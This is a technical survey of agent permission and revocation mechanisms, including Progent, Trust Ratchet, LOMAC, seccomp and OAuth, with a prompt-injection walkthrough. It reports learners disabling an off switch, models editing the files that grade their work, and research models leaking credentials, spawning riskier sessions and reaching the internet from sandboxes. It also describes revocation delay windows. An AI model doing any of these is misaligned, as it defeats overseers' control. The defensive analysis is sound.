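*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result to almost any rule that changes an agent's actions, including rules that depend on its whole policy. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without the changes, as long as every action is still executed infinitely often in every state. Algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward adapt to the changes, so they may learn to evade them.

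Ignoring changes to its actions can also lead a learner to behave harmfully. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it didn't account for the loss of control, while ordinary SARSA avoided it. In another test, SARSA disabled its off switch and Q-learning left the switch alone. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the operator's interruption as a change to the agent's action.

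The guarantee for a single learner doesn't carry over to a group. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that agents also learn from each other's behaviour, which interruptions change. If an operator often stops one robot in a corridor, a second robot may learn to avoid the corridor, even if both robots use Q-learning and the second has never been interrupted.

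## Progent, where an agent's tool permissions narrow unless someone approves

A language model can do tasks for a person if a program gives it tools, such as email, a calendar or a bank account. The model writes a tool call, naming a tool and its arguments, such as a recipient and a message. The program executes the call and shows the model the result, then the model writes its next call. Such an agent usually doesn't learn during a task, so the concern here is whether it causes harm rather than whether its learning converges.

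Much of the danger comes from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and hopes that the model follows them. This can work because the model reads its instructions and its tool results as one stream of text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025, since revised) presents a system that checks every tool call against a list of permission rules, rather than relying on the model to recognise these attacks.

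### An email with an attack inside

Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever an email titled "TODOs for the week" requires. The agent has to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com.

Each rule in Progent's list allows or forbids a tool and may set conditions on the tool's arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. After each tool call, the model may propose a new list.

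| Step | Rule list in force | Type of change | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for emails with this sender and subject | First list | Finds the to-do email |
| 2 | Also read emails, look up Slack details and post to Slack | Expansion, needs approval | Learns that the user's Slack name is alice |
| 3 | Same, but post only to alice | Narrowing, automatic | Reads 20 emails, including the attacker's |
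| 4 | Same as step 3 | None | Tries to forward the inbox, but Progent blocks the call |
| 5 | Same as step 3 | None | Posts the summary to alice |

At step 4, the attacker has fooled the agent but has not changed the list. If the attacker had also fooled the model that writes the list, that model might have proposed a rule allowing the agent to send email. The rule would expand the agent's permissions, so someone would have to approve it.

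### How Progent tells narrowing from expansion

Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that list P allows. A new list P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. A list that drops ten permissions and adds one is therefore an expansion.

Progent turns the rules into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new list allows and the old one doesn't. This avoids comparing the sets call by call, which would be impossible because there are endless possible messages.

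The change from step 2 to step 3 is a narrowing because the old list allows every Slack message, so the solver can't find a message to alice that the old list forbids. Returning to the old list would need approval because it would allow a message to bob, which the new list forbids. Persuasive text in an email can influence what the model proposes, but not how the solver classifies the proposal.

### What monotonic confinement guarantees

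Between one approved expansion and the next, the lists satisfy

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. The agent's permissions can only shrink until someone approves an expansion, and then they can only shrink from the expanded set. Every call the agent makes must be one that the first list or the most recently approved expansion allowed.

The guarantee depends on that first list. If it lets the agent email anyone, an attacker can exploit this without any expansion of the agent's permissions. Progent also can't stop attacks that use only calls the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product, or attacks that make the agent give the user misleading text. Its rules are based on a call's arguments, not on where the data in them came from, so Progent doesn't automatically narrow an agent's permissions when the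 agent reads sensitive data.

The counting argument doesn't limit how many times permissions can narrow here, because a list could keep excluding one more possible recipient forever. This hardly matters in practice, since each task has a maximum number of steps.

### Tests with every expansion approved

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks and attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, while ASB has ten other scenarios. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both as the agent and to write the rule lists. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as without Progent.

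In these tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so monotonic confinement never stopped an attack. The results instead show that GPT-4o wrote good lists and that attackers seldom got it to write bad ones. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Shi and colleagues then compared four ways of handling updates on AgentDojo:

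| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | None | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Applied | Refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
| Human review | Applied | Reviewed | 0% |

The first list produced most of the reduction in attack success, lowering it to 2.5% by itself with little effect on task success. Automatic approval improved both figures, because the model could add permissions the task turned out to need and remove ones it didn't.

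With automatic denial, permissions can only shrink. It was the safest of the three automatic settings, but it can never allow a call that the first list forbids. In the email example, the agent would find the to-do email but have no permission to post the summary. Automatic denial therefore suits tasks where the model can predict every necessary call from the user's request.

Most AgentDojo tasks are like this. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. This probably also helps explain why only 6% of updates in Shi and colleagues' tests were expansions. They had also allowed harmless read-only tools from the start, which removed another reason to expand permissions. A user whose tasks resemble the email example would have to approve expansions more often.

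The 0% for human review depends on a careful reviewer. Shi and colleagues' reviewer also checked the first list, never gave the agent unrestricted use of sensitive tools such as money transfers, and rejected any malicious address. Real users may start approving requests without reading them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that an attacker can also try to deceive the reviewer.

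The results held with models other than GPT-4o. Attack success stayed below 5% when other models wrote the lists, and fell from 6.8% to 0.5% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the model that updates the list, including one that automatically searches for effective wording. These raised attack success only marginally. But the tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and Li and colleagues suspect that many newer ones have been trained on the standard attack. If so, Progent would add less protection against it.

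### Independent tests found a higher cost

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo experiment on a subset of tasks with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in both roles. Progent again greatly reduced attack success, from 25.8% to 4.2%. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. A weak model may write rule lists too poorly for Progent to be worthwhile.

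Li and colleagues found a larger loss with stronger models. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in which the agent must revise its plan as it goes. Its tasks average 7.1 steps and 33 available tools, compared with 3.5 and 20 in AgentDojo. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
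| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. But attacks would also mostly fail against an agent that can do very little, so the low rate is weak evidence that Progent distinguishes harmful tool calls from useful ones.

According to Li and colleagues, Progent has trouble assigning the right permissions when there are many tools, and the errors accumulate until it blocks almost every useful tool. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of removing a call that the agent still needs, and that removed calls are never restored. The chance that the agent still has every call it needs is then 73% after three updates and 48% after seven. Some failures may instead come from initial lists that were too narrow, and Li and colleagues' results don't separate these from failures caused by later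 narrowing. They also cite Progent under an earlier title, so the revised version may do better.

### When narrowing does harm

Shi and colleagues let an agent's permissions narrow without approval because, they write, "Narrowing is safe, since it only removes permissions". This is true if the only danger is that the agent makes a harmful call, but sometimes an agent has to make a call to prevent harm, and narrowing can remove its permission to do so.

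Suppose an agent maintains a website, and its list allows it to install updates, restore the previous version and alert an engineer. After the agent installs an update, the model decides that the task is almost finished and proposes a list that allows only updates. The solver correctly finds that the new list is narrower, and Progent applies it. If the site then crashes, the agent can't restore the previous version or alert an engineer. The solver only compares sets of allowed calls, so it treats removing the ability to undo a change the same way as removing the ability to delete something.

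The premise holds if the agent can safely stop at any point. An agent summarising emails can stop safely, but one that has cancelled a flight and not yet booked the replacement can't. Because doing nothing may be unsafe, every state must keep at least one safe action, as with the viability kernel.

Narrowing permissions can also push the agent towards a worse action. When Progent blocks a call, its default error message encourages the agent to try other tools. If an agent tidying an inbox loses permission to archive emails but can still delete them, it may start deleting them.

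An attacker could deliberately cause the permissions to narrow. If text in an email led the model to treat Slack as unnecessary for the rest of the task, Progent would remove the permission without asking anyone, and the user wouldn't get the summary. The model could restore the permission in a later update under automatic approval, but under automatic denial the agent would lose it for the rest of the task.

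Shi and colleagues' threat model focuses on unauthorised calls, and the adaptive attacks they describe try to get such calls through. They don't describe attacks meant to make the permission list needlessly narrow, but *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates a similar attack on other language model safeguards, where an attacker deliberately triggers false alarms to block legitimate requests.

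Progent's generic rules could protect recovery actions. A person writes these rules, which stay fixed and take priority over the list for the current task. If a generic rule allows the agent to restore the website, no later narrowing can take that permission away. But an attacker who fools the agent can also use that permission, perhaps to undo a security fix.

Generic rules can also forbid calls permanently. Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the combined rules never allow a call that the generic rules alone would block. Their procedure contradicts this, because it uses the task's list to determine whether to allow a call that the generic rules don't mention. A designer therefore has to forbid a dangerous call explicitly in the generic rules, rather than just leave it out.

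### Fixed authority for an agent that keeps learning

Progent's permission lists change while the agent's model usually stays the same. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) instead study an agent that keeps learning after deployment while its authority stays fixed.

The operator writes a commitment that sets out the agent's purpose, its forbidden effects and a ceiling on its authority. When the agent starts, anyone can recompute the commitment's cryptographic hash, a short code derived from its contents, to check that nobody has altered it. The agent may gain memories and skills, and even change its model's weights, but these learned parts can't rewrite the commitment or the gate that checks each action. Raising the ceiling or swapping one permission for another needs the operator's signature, but lowering the ceiling needs no approval, as in Progent.

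The gate classifies actions by their effects. If an agent labels an edit "update value" but the edit changes the file used to grade its work, the gate treats it as tampering. The gate can also let an agent read a secret and use the network but block a program that sends the secret over the network.

Qin and colleagues prove that, over n checks, the probability that the agent ever exceeds its ceiling is at most

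δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The three terms are the probabilities that the gate misjudges an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone defeats the cryptography. None of them depends on what the agent has learned. The agent uses its past refusals to write itself a safety principle. If the principle is wrong, the agent may avoid safe actions, but it can't gain authority.

The first term is the hardest to control. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no method can reliably determine what an arbitrary program will do. In a test with 32 disguised attempts at forbidden file operations, a blocklist of names let through 75%. A monitor that also tracked which files the program opened caught all 32, but the test covered a small, structured set of actions.

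A ceiling that never moves helps a learner in the same way a fixed shield does. If the ceiling tightens, the settling argument applies until the operator next signs an expansion, because the ceiling is a finite list of capabilities. The objection about recovery actions also applies, because tightening requires no signature even if it removes the agent's ability to raise an alarm.

Qin and colleagues also tested the gate on two small models that had to repair faulty code. In all 12 runs of its hardest task without the gate, each model tried to edit the file that graded its work. The gate blocked every attempt, but neither model then repaired the code properly.

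Another experiment measured the timidity. The Mistral model chose forbidden actions 86% of the time without a principle and 11% of the time with one it had written itself. But with the principle, it also avoided 26% of the permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones. A reminder to be careful caused no such avoidance. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made neither kind of error, with or without a principle.

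### Testing whether a permission was needed

Progent never checks whether the agent can still do its job after its permissions narrow. The agent in *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) does check this for some of its resources. It starts with a modest set of tools, permissions, memory and other resources. If it fails a task, it tries to work out what was missing and expands only that, within a fixed outer limit. It can ask for a new permission, but a separate mechanism has to grant it.

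After the agent succeeds, AgentBetta can remove one resource and run the task again, keeping the reduction only if the agent still succeeds. In Babu's experiments, the agent passed 56% of 2,393 such tests, and 78 of the 156 that affected its tools. The tasks were artificial and had predictable outcomes, so these rates may not carry over to real work, but they suggest that a successful agent often still needs the tools it has. Babu reports no tests that reduced permissions.

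Re-running a task is possible only in a simulator or another setting where the agent can safely repeat its actions. It would also miss the problem with the website, because the agent needs permission to restore the previous version only when an update goes wrong. If the update works in the repeat run, that permission will appear unnecessary.

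## Permissions that narrow within a single task or process

Progent narrows an agent's permissions when a language model proposes narrowing them. In a simpler arrangement, operating systems let a program give up some of its own permissions, which it can't get back while it runs.

### Programs that give up their own permissions

Suppose a web server reads its configuration file at startup and then answers requests from strangers. One of them may exploit a bug to take control of the server. The attacker can then do whatever the server is permitted to do, so the server should already have given up every permission it no longer needs. It must also be unable to regain those permissions, because otherwise the attacker could regain them too.

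On the OpenBSD operating system, the server can do this with a call named pledge. The *pledge(2)* manual page describes about three dozen groups of operations, such as reading files or using the network. The program lists the groups it will still need, and the rest become unavailable. Our server might keep file reading and networking at first, then call pledge again without file reading once it has its configuration. Later calls can only shorten the list, and a call that tries to add a group normally fails. If the program attempts a forbidden operation, the system usually kills it.

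A second call, unveil, limits which files a program can see. According to OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page, the first use of it hides the whole filesystem except for one named path. Later uses can reveal more paths, so the visible set can grow again until the program locks the list.

A false exclusion here is a programming error. The server crashes, the developer adds the missing group or path, and the next run starts with it. Each run therefore acts as a reset boundary. This works well for a web server, which needs much the same permissions every time, but is harder to apply to an agent that may need a permission nobody foresaw.

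On Linux, a program can install a seccomp filter, a small piece of code that checks each request the program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a program installs several filters and they disagree, the strictest result wins, as Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains. Writing Fᵢ for the requests that filter i allows, the program's permission set is

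F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

Adding a filter can never enlarge this set, so this approach, unlike Progent, doesn't need a solver to check whether a change narrows permissions. But the filters are crude, because they can read the numbers in a request but not the text those numbers point to. A filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but not opening one particular file by name.

### What a new program inherits

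These restrictions achieve little if a program can escape them by starting another one. On Unix-like systems, a process can replace the program it is running by calling execve. Some programs gain extra rights when they start this way, because an administrator has marked them to run with the administrator's rights. The Linux flag no_new_privs prevents such gains. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* says that any process can set the flag and none can unset it.

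| Mechanism | What the program gives up | What the next program starts with |
|---|---|---|
| pledge | Groups of operations | A list prepared in advance, or no restriction |
| unveil | Access to most files | No restriction |
| seccomp | Requests that a filter rejects | The same filters |
| no_new_privs | Gaining rights through execve | The same flag |

An attacker who controls a pledged server can therefore escape the pledge if the server kept permission to run other programs and set no list of permissions for them. OpenBSD's manual says that the new program "hopefully makes a new pledge soon", but an attacker would choose a program that doesn't make one.

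The Linux flag has gaps too. It doesn't remove rights the process already has, and a sufficiently privileged process can still switch to another user's account. The flag can also stop permissions from narrowing later, because some Linux security modules tighten a program's restrictions when it starts but may not do so if the flag is set.

An ordinary program must set no_new_privs before it can install a seccomp filter. Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* explains why. Some programs start with administrator rights and give them up by calling setuid. Without the flag, a malicious user could install a filter that makes setuid report success without doing anything, then start one of these programs, which would keep its administrator rights. The filter only takes away an action, but the program needed that action to be safe, so this is another exception to Progent's premise that narrowing is always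 safe. With the flag set, the program never gains administrator rights.

### Reading that reduces what a program may write

A developer decides when a program calls pledge. Under the low-water-mark rule, an older idea from military computer security, the program's own reading triggers the narrowing. Each file and each process has an integrity level, which reflects how far others can rely on it. When process s reads file o, its level changes to

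level(s) ← min(level(s), level(o))

The process may write only to files at or below its own level. Reading an untrusted download lowers that level, so the process can no longer alter the system's configuration. Its level never rises, so the set of files it may write can only shrink as long as the files keep their levels.

The rule also covers indirect routes. If a demoted process copies part of the download into another file, that file must be low-level, because the process can write only to low-level files. A high-level process that later reads the file is demoted too.

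*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) applied this rule to Linux with two levels. System programs and configuration files are high, while users' files and the network are low. LOMAC demotes a high process as soon as it reads something low, even if an administrator started it, and every process it then creates also starts low. LOMAC demotes the process whether or not the data corrupted it, because it can't detect the difference.

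LOMAC's overhead was modest, with a Linux kernel build taking 3.1% longer. It was also unobtrusive. Fraser once reinstalled it on a colleague's workstation and forgot to mention it. The colleague, who was using the machine lightly at the time, didn't notice for 11 days.

But some essential programs can't work under the rule. The system log program collects messages from low processes and writes them to a high file, which LOMAC is designed to prevent. An administrator who logs in remotely has to change high files through a program that reads from the network. Fraser therefore exempted a short list of trusted programs from demotion. Each exemption fixes a false exclusion but could become a false retention, because an attacker who takes over an exempt program while it runs at the high level can alter high files. This version also didn't control changes made to files through memory, so a demoted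 process could get around the rule.

Demotion can also break a program in the middle of its work. If an editor has a configuration file open and then reads a downloaded template, the low-water-mark rule stops it from saving the configuration file. Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab calls this self-revocation in *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* and points out that application writers rarely prepare for it. SRFD instead refuses to open the template. The user still can't both read the template and save the configuration file, but programs usually handle a failure to open a file better than a failure to save one.

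Withdrawing access to a file that is already open can also be difficult. If IBM's SLIM module can't safely withdraw a process's write access, it denies the read that would have triggered the demotion, according to *Re: mprotect abuse in slim* (Zohar, 2007), a message to the Linux kernel mailing list. The process therefore never has both the untrusted data and permission to write to trusted files. Zohar reports that SLIM had to deny reads for this reason in only a few cases during testing.

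### The Trust Ratchet

LOMAC keeps untrusted data out of trusted files. The operator of an AI agent may also need to keep confidential data from reaching outsiders. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 paper from the network and security company Cloudflare, proposes the Trust Ratchet for this purpose. Before an agent reads sensitive data, the system removes some of the ways the agent could send it elsewhere.

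Each task has a ceiling on its permissions. Someone writes a template of allowed operations once for each kind of task, such as reconciling accounts. When a task starts, the system keeps only the permissions in the template that the requester and the agent service both have, then applies any limits set by the owners of the data. If the template allows five operations and the requester may perform only four of them, the task gets at most four.

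Nobody can raise this ceiling during the task. Progent lets a person approve an expansion, but Silverlock lets them approve only specific high-risk actions that the current permissions already cover. Silverlock argues that people who are constantly asked for approval stop reading the requests, as happened with User Account Control prompts in Windows.

The policy lists in advance which events trigger the ratchet, which permissions each event removes and which components must apply the change. The model doesn't decide any of this. An operator can therefore inspect and test the restrictions before the agent runs, whereas an emergency withdrawal has to respond to whatever has gone wrong.

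### Closing the exits before the data arrives

An agent's permissions may be enforced by several components, such as the harness (the program that carries out the model's tool calls), which checks each call, and separate network controls, which check outgoing connections. If sensitive data reaches the model while one of these components still applies the old rules, the agent can send that data out. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, an agent whose permission stays cached two seconds too long can send out 25 megabytes.

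The ratchet therefore follows a fixed order:

1. The harness holds the sensitive response where the model can't read it.
2. The system records the new, narrower state.
3. Every enforcement point stops using the old state and clears its cached decisions. The harness cancels work that began under the old rules or lets it finish, and the network controls close or recheck open connections.
4. Every enforcement point acknowledges the new state.
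5. The harness releases the response to the model.

Updates to the state happen one at a time. Suppose one part of the agent reads a document after which the agent should lose permission to use external email, while another part reads one after which it should lose permission to share files. If both updates started from the original permissions and saved their results, the second one saved would restore the permission the first had removed.

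If an acknowledgement is late or missing, the response stays blocked. This protects the data, but the task may fail. If there are five enforcement points and each independently fails to acknowledge one change in 1,000, about one change in 200 will block a response.

Linux solves a smaller version of this problem for programs with several threads, which are parallel strands of work in one process. A seccomp option applies a new filter to every thread, or to none if any thread can't adopt it. The ratchet can't easily do the same, because a component that has already adopted the narrower state can't go back without restoring permissions. A failed update could therefore leave the agent with fewer permissions and without the data it requested. Silverlock doesn't describe a way to undo such an update.

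Cancelling work is also risky. According to the Linux man-pages, killing a single thread is likely to leave its process in a permanently inconsistent state. Similarly, an agent cancelled partway through a task could have sent a payment but not yet recorded it. Letting the work finish avoids this but delays the response.

### Reconciling two ledgers

Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night under a permission ceiling that lasts ten minutes. The agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's message channel. It can also contact vendor support about certain exceptions.

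| Operation | At the start | After the agent fetches the report |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the processor's report | Allowed | Removed |
| Read the first ledger | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the second ledger | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contact vendor support | Allowed | Removed |
| Post a summary to the finance channel | Allowed | Allowed |

The policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it until every component has switched to the permissions in the right-hand column. The agent then reads the ledgers, one of which contains an attacker's hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the harness rejects the call. If the agent tries to connect to the same destination directly, the network controls block that too.

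The agent could still try to hide account details in the summary. To prevent this, the summary has a fixed format with a status and numerical totals but no free text. The finance channel is also fixed, so the agent can't choose another recipient.

This sequence stops the attack but makes the support operation much less useful. If the exceptions include mismatches between the report and the ledgers, the agent can discover a mismatch only after fetching the report, when it can no longer contact support. If the report is incomplete, the agent can't fetch it again either. These restrictions may be acceptable, but on a night without an attack they are false exclusions.

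### When permissions return

Permissions removed by the ratchet return only in a newly authorised task that is isolated from the old one. In the ledger example, a mistaken removal can therefore last at most ten minutes. This is an advantage over a shrink-only rule that applies for the agent's lifetime.

Resetting permissions for each new task helps most with mistakes peculiar to one run, such as misclassifying an unusual file. If the mistake is in the policy or the template, every new task repeats it. Suppose the policy wrongly treats a harmless report as protected, which prevents the agent from finishing a nightly task. If the owner takes three weeks to correct the policy, the agent will fail on 21 nights, even though no single exclusion lasts more than ten minutes.

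A reset could also let the agent escape the restriction. It could save the account history in a file, which a new task with access to vendor support could then open and send. Silverlock therefore requires protected data entering a new task to keep a classification at least as restrictive as its source, and the task starts in the corresponding restricted state. The system checks prompts and saved memories the same way before it enables any tools, and a task with unclassified inputs either starts restricted or doesn't start. LOMAC does something similar with its file levels, but OpenBSD's unveil has no equivalent protection when a new program starts.

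The same requirement makes it harder to deal with an honest mismatch. If the agent finds a missing payment, a new task would need the payment's details to ask vendor support about it. Those details are protected, so the new task would start without access to support. Someone or something with the authority to declassify the details would have to do so first, perhaps by confirming that the vendor may see one transaction number and one amount. Silverlock allows this step but doesn't specify how it should work. I think it is the most delicate part of the design, because careless declassification would undo the ratchet's protection, while very strict declassification would make the exclusion permanent in practice.

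Classifications may also spread from one task to later ones. If everything a restricted task writes is restricted, and an agent loads notes from its earlier tasks each time it starts, one sensitive record could eventually leave every new task restricted. Operators would then be tempted to declassify notes routinely, much as LOMAC had to exempt programs that couldn't work under its rule.

### Correcting the next task's template

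The system logs every blocked call that passes through its enforcement points, so limits that are too tight leave evidence. A separate process, the Grant Review Loop, uses this log to propose changes to the templates. It may propose removing a permission that goes unused in many successful runs. If a call is repeatedly blocked and the work then fails, it may propose adding the permission, provided that the task's definition and the data's owner support the change. A person must approve each proposal, and changes affect only future tasks.

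Repeated denials are weak evidence by themselves because, as Silverlock notes, an attacker can make an agent attempt a forbidden call until the call looks routine. If permission changes apply only to later tasks, the reviewer has time to notice the manipulation, and the attacker gains nothing in the task under attack.

Lack of use is also weak evidence that an agent doesn't need a permission, such as the website agent's permission to restore the previous version. If an agent needs such a permission in 1% of its runs, there is about a 37% chance that it won't need it in the next 100. Looking only at successful runs makes the problem worse, since runs that need recovery often fail.

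The log nevertheless gives the designer more information than a learner has after it stops trying a forbidden action, because a language-model agent may still attempt the action and the log records the attempt. The designer can't tell from the log whether the action would have been safe.

### Limits of the design

The ratchet can't stop a leak through a route that bypasses the harness and the network controls, through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, or through an output format that can carry too much information. The harness and the network controls depend on the same record of the current state, so they must block requests if that record becomes unavailable. Silverlock acknowledges these limits and predicts that broad restrictions will block some harmless actions.

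Agents that serve several people are a harder problem. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent has used those figures to answer Alice, it might reveal them when Bob asks a question. Restricting the agent to what both may see would prevent this but make it less useful to Alice. A separate task for each person would also work, but the agent would lose the shared context that makes it helpful to a team. Silverlock doesn't claim to have solved this, and the design assumes that each task has one fixed set of underlying permissions.

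The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture, and Silverlock gives no measurements of the ratchet. No one appears to have independently tested or assessed it either. The ledger example shows how the ratchet should stop one attack, but not how often it would block legitimate work or how long the updates would take. Those figures could change the verdict considerably, as independent tests did for Progent.

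## Revoking the permissions of deployed agents

The Trust Ratchet removes permissions before sensitive data reaches an agent. A revocation usually comes later, when the agent may already be doing damage with a permission it holds. The operator wants the revocation to take effect at once, but parts of the system can keep using the old permission for seconds or hours. The operator can also reverse a revocation, so somebody eventually has to decide whether to restore the permission.

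### What a revocation has to reach

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. The finance manager notices a payment to an unknown account and withdraws the agent's permission to pay anyone. Money can still leave the company in several ways.

| What is left over | Why payments can continue | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The agent holds a token that the bank accepts | Invalidating the token |
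| Cached decision | A gateway approved the agent a minute ago and reuses the answer | Clearing the cache |
| Queued action | A payment due at 12:30 passed its check that morning | Cancelling it, or checking again when it runs |
| Open connection | The bank checks permission only when a connection opens | Closing the connection |
| Sub-agent | The agent started a helper that has its own token | Revoking the helper's token too |

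Checking permission when each payment executes handles both queued payments and connections that are already open. Revoking the permissions of helper agents is harder because the operator needs a record of which agent started which. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that started a second coding-agent session from inside its own, with a riskier setting than it needed.

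An agent's credentials can still be misused after the agent is stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access token in a public code repository. Anyone who copied the token could have used it until somebody invalidated it, even after the model was stopped. Other OpenAI agents found developer keys online and used them to get US government data. An operator can't revoke keys that somebody else issued, so it has to block the agent's access to the service or ask the issuer to revoke the keys.

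### Tokens that outlive the decision

Many programs access other services through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program receives an access token, which it presents with each request, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a program can ask the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, to cancel either kind.

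If the operator cancels only the agent's access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can use it to get another access token. If the operator cancels the refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel all those based on the same grant of access. This includes a helper's token if it came from that grant, but not if the helper obtained a separate grant.

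The server sends the same success code whether it has just cancelled a token or doesn't recognise it, because the submitted token is useless either way. An operator who pastes in the wrong string therefore sees a success while the real token keeps working. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program must treat the token as still existing.

Lodderstedt and colleagues had cooperative programs in mind, such as an app whose user has logged out. The revocation request has to come from the program that owns the token, and an operator can't count on a misbehaving agent to send one. The standard also allows account owners and authorisation servers to withdraw access without the program's help.

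How soon the withdrawal takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. Some tokens are only reference numbers, so the service has to look up their permissions on the authorisation server, and a revocation takes effect at the next request. Other tokens contain their own permissions and expiry time. The service can read these without contacting the authorisation server, so it keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

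Suppose an agent receives a self-contained token at 12:00 that is valid for 10 minutes, and the operator cancels the refresh token at 12:01. The agent can't renew its access, but it keeps its current access until 12:10. If an agent renews each token as it expires and the revocation comes at a random moment, its access lasts another 5 minutes on average. In the worst case, the operator acts just after a token is issued, and the agent has almost the full 10 minutes left. An agent that makes one call every two seconds could make up to 300 calls in that time.

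Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but give the authorisation server more work. The table assumes 1,000 agents, each making a call every two seconds.

| Method | Longest access after revocation | Requests to the authorisation server |
|---|---|---|
| 10-minute tokens, checked locally | 10 minutes | About 2 per second |
| 1-minute tokens, checked locally | 1 minute | About 17 per second |
| Server's answer cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | About 33 per second |
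| Every call checked with the server | Almost none | 500 per second |

Short token lifetimes also make the agents more dependent on the server. A two-minute outage stops all 1,000 agents if their tokens last one minute, but only about 200 if the tokens last ten minutes and their expiry times are evenly spread.

### From an alert to a halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central off switch that the company has built for its research jobs. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. This takes up to 35 seconds because the system caches earlier authorisations. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

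If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses every request from the jobs it covers until the service returns. Self-contained tokens, by contrast, keep working until they expire, even if the authorisation server is down. Under OpenAI's design, one fault can halt all its frontier research jobs, but a model can't escape control by disabling Control Room.

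Cutting off a model's output prevents it from choosing further actions, but it doesn't cancel a payment the model has already scheduled or stop a program it has started. The operator still has to deal with the other items in the first table.

The 35 seconds also begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An hour could therefore pass before the halt order, and the 35 seconds would add about 1%.

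On 20 September 2026, a research model got limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown didn't happen. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI had a system that automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet.

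Anthropic has tried to remove the delay by acting before the tool call runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape a testing environment or probe it aggressively. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks that action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than revoking permissions, but it works only for behaviour the classifier recognises, and a false alarm ends a harmless task.

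### Losing access in the middle of a job

Lodderstedt and colleagues expect programs to cope with losing a token at any time. If an attacker guesses a token and uses it only to request revocation, they write, the program has to ask the user for access again, but "No further damage is done". That is reasonable for an app with a person at the screen. An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask and may be halfway through a task.

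Suppose the agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 100, and loses access to both databases partway through. If it copies each batch before deleting the originals, every record survives, although the records are split between the two databases. If it deletes the originals first, a revocation between the two steps could destroy up to 100 records.

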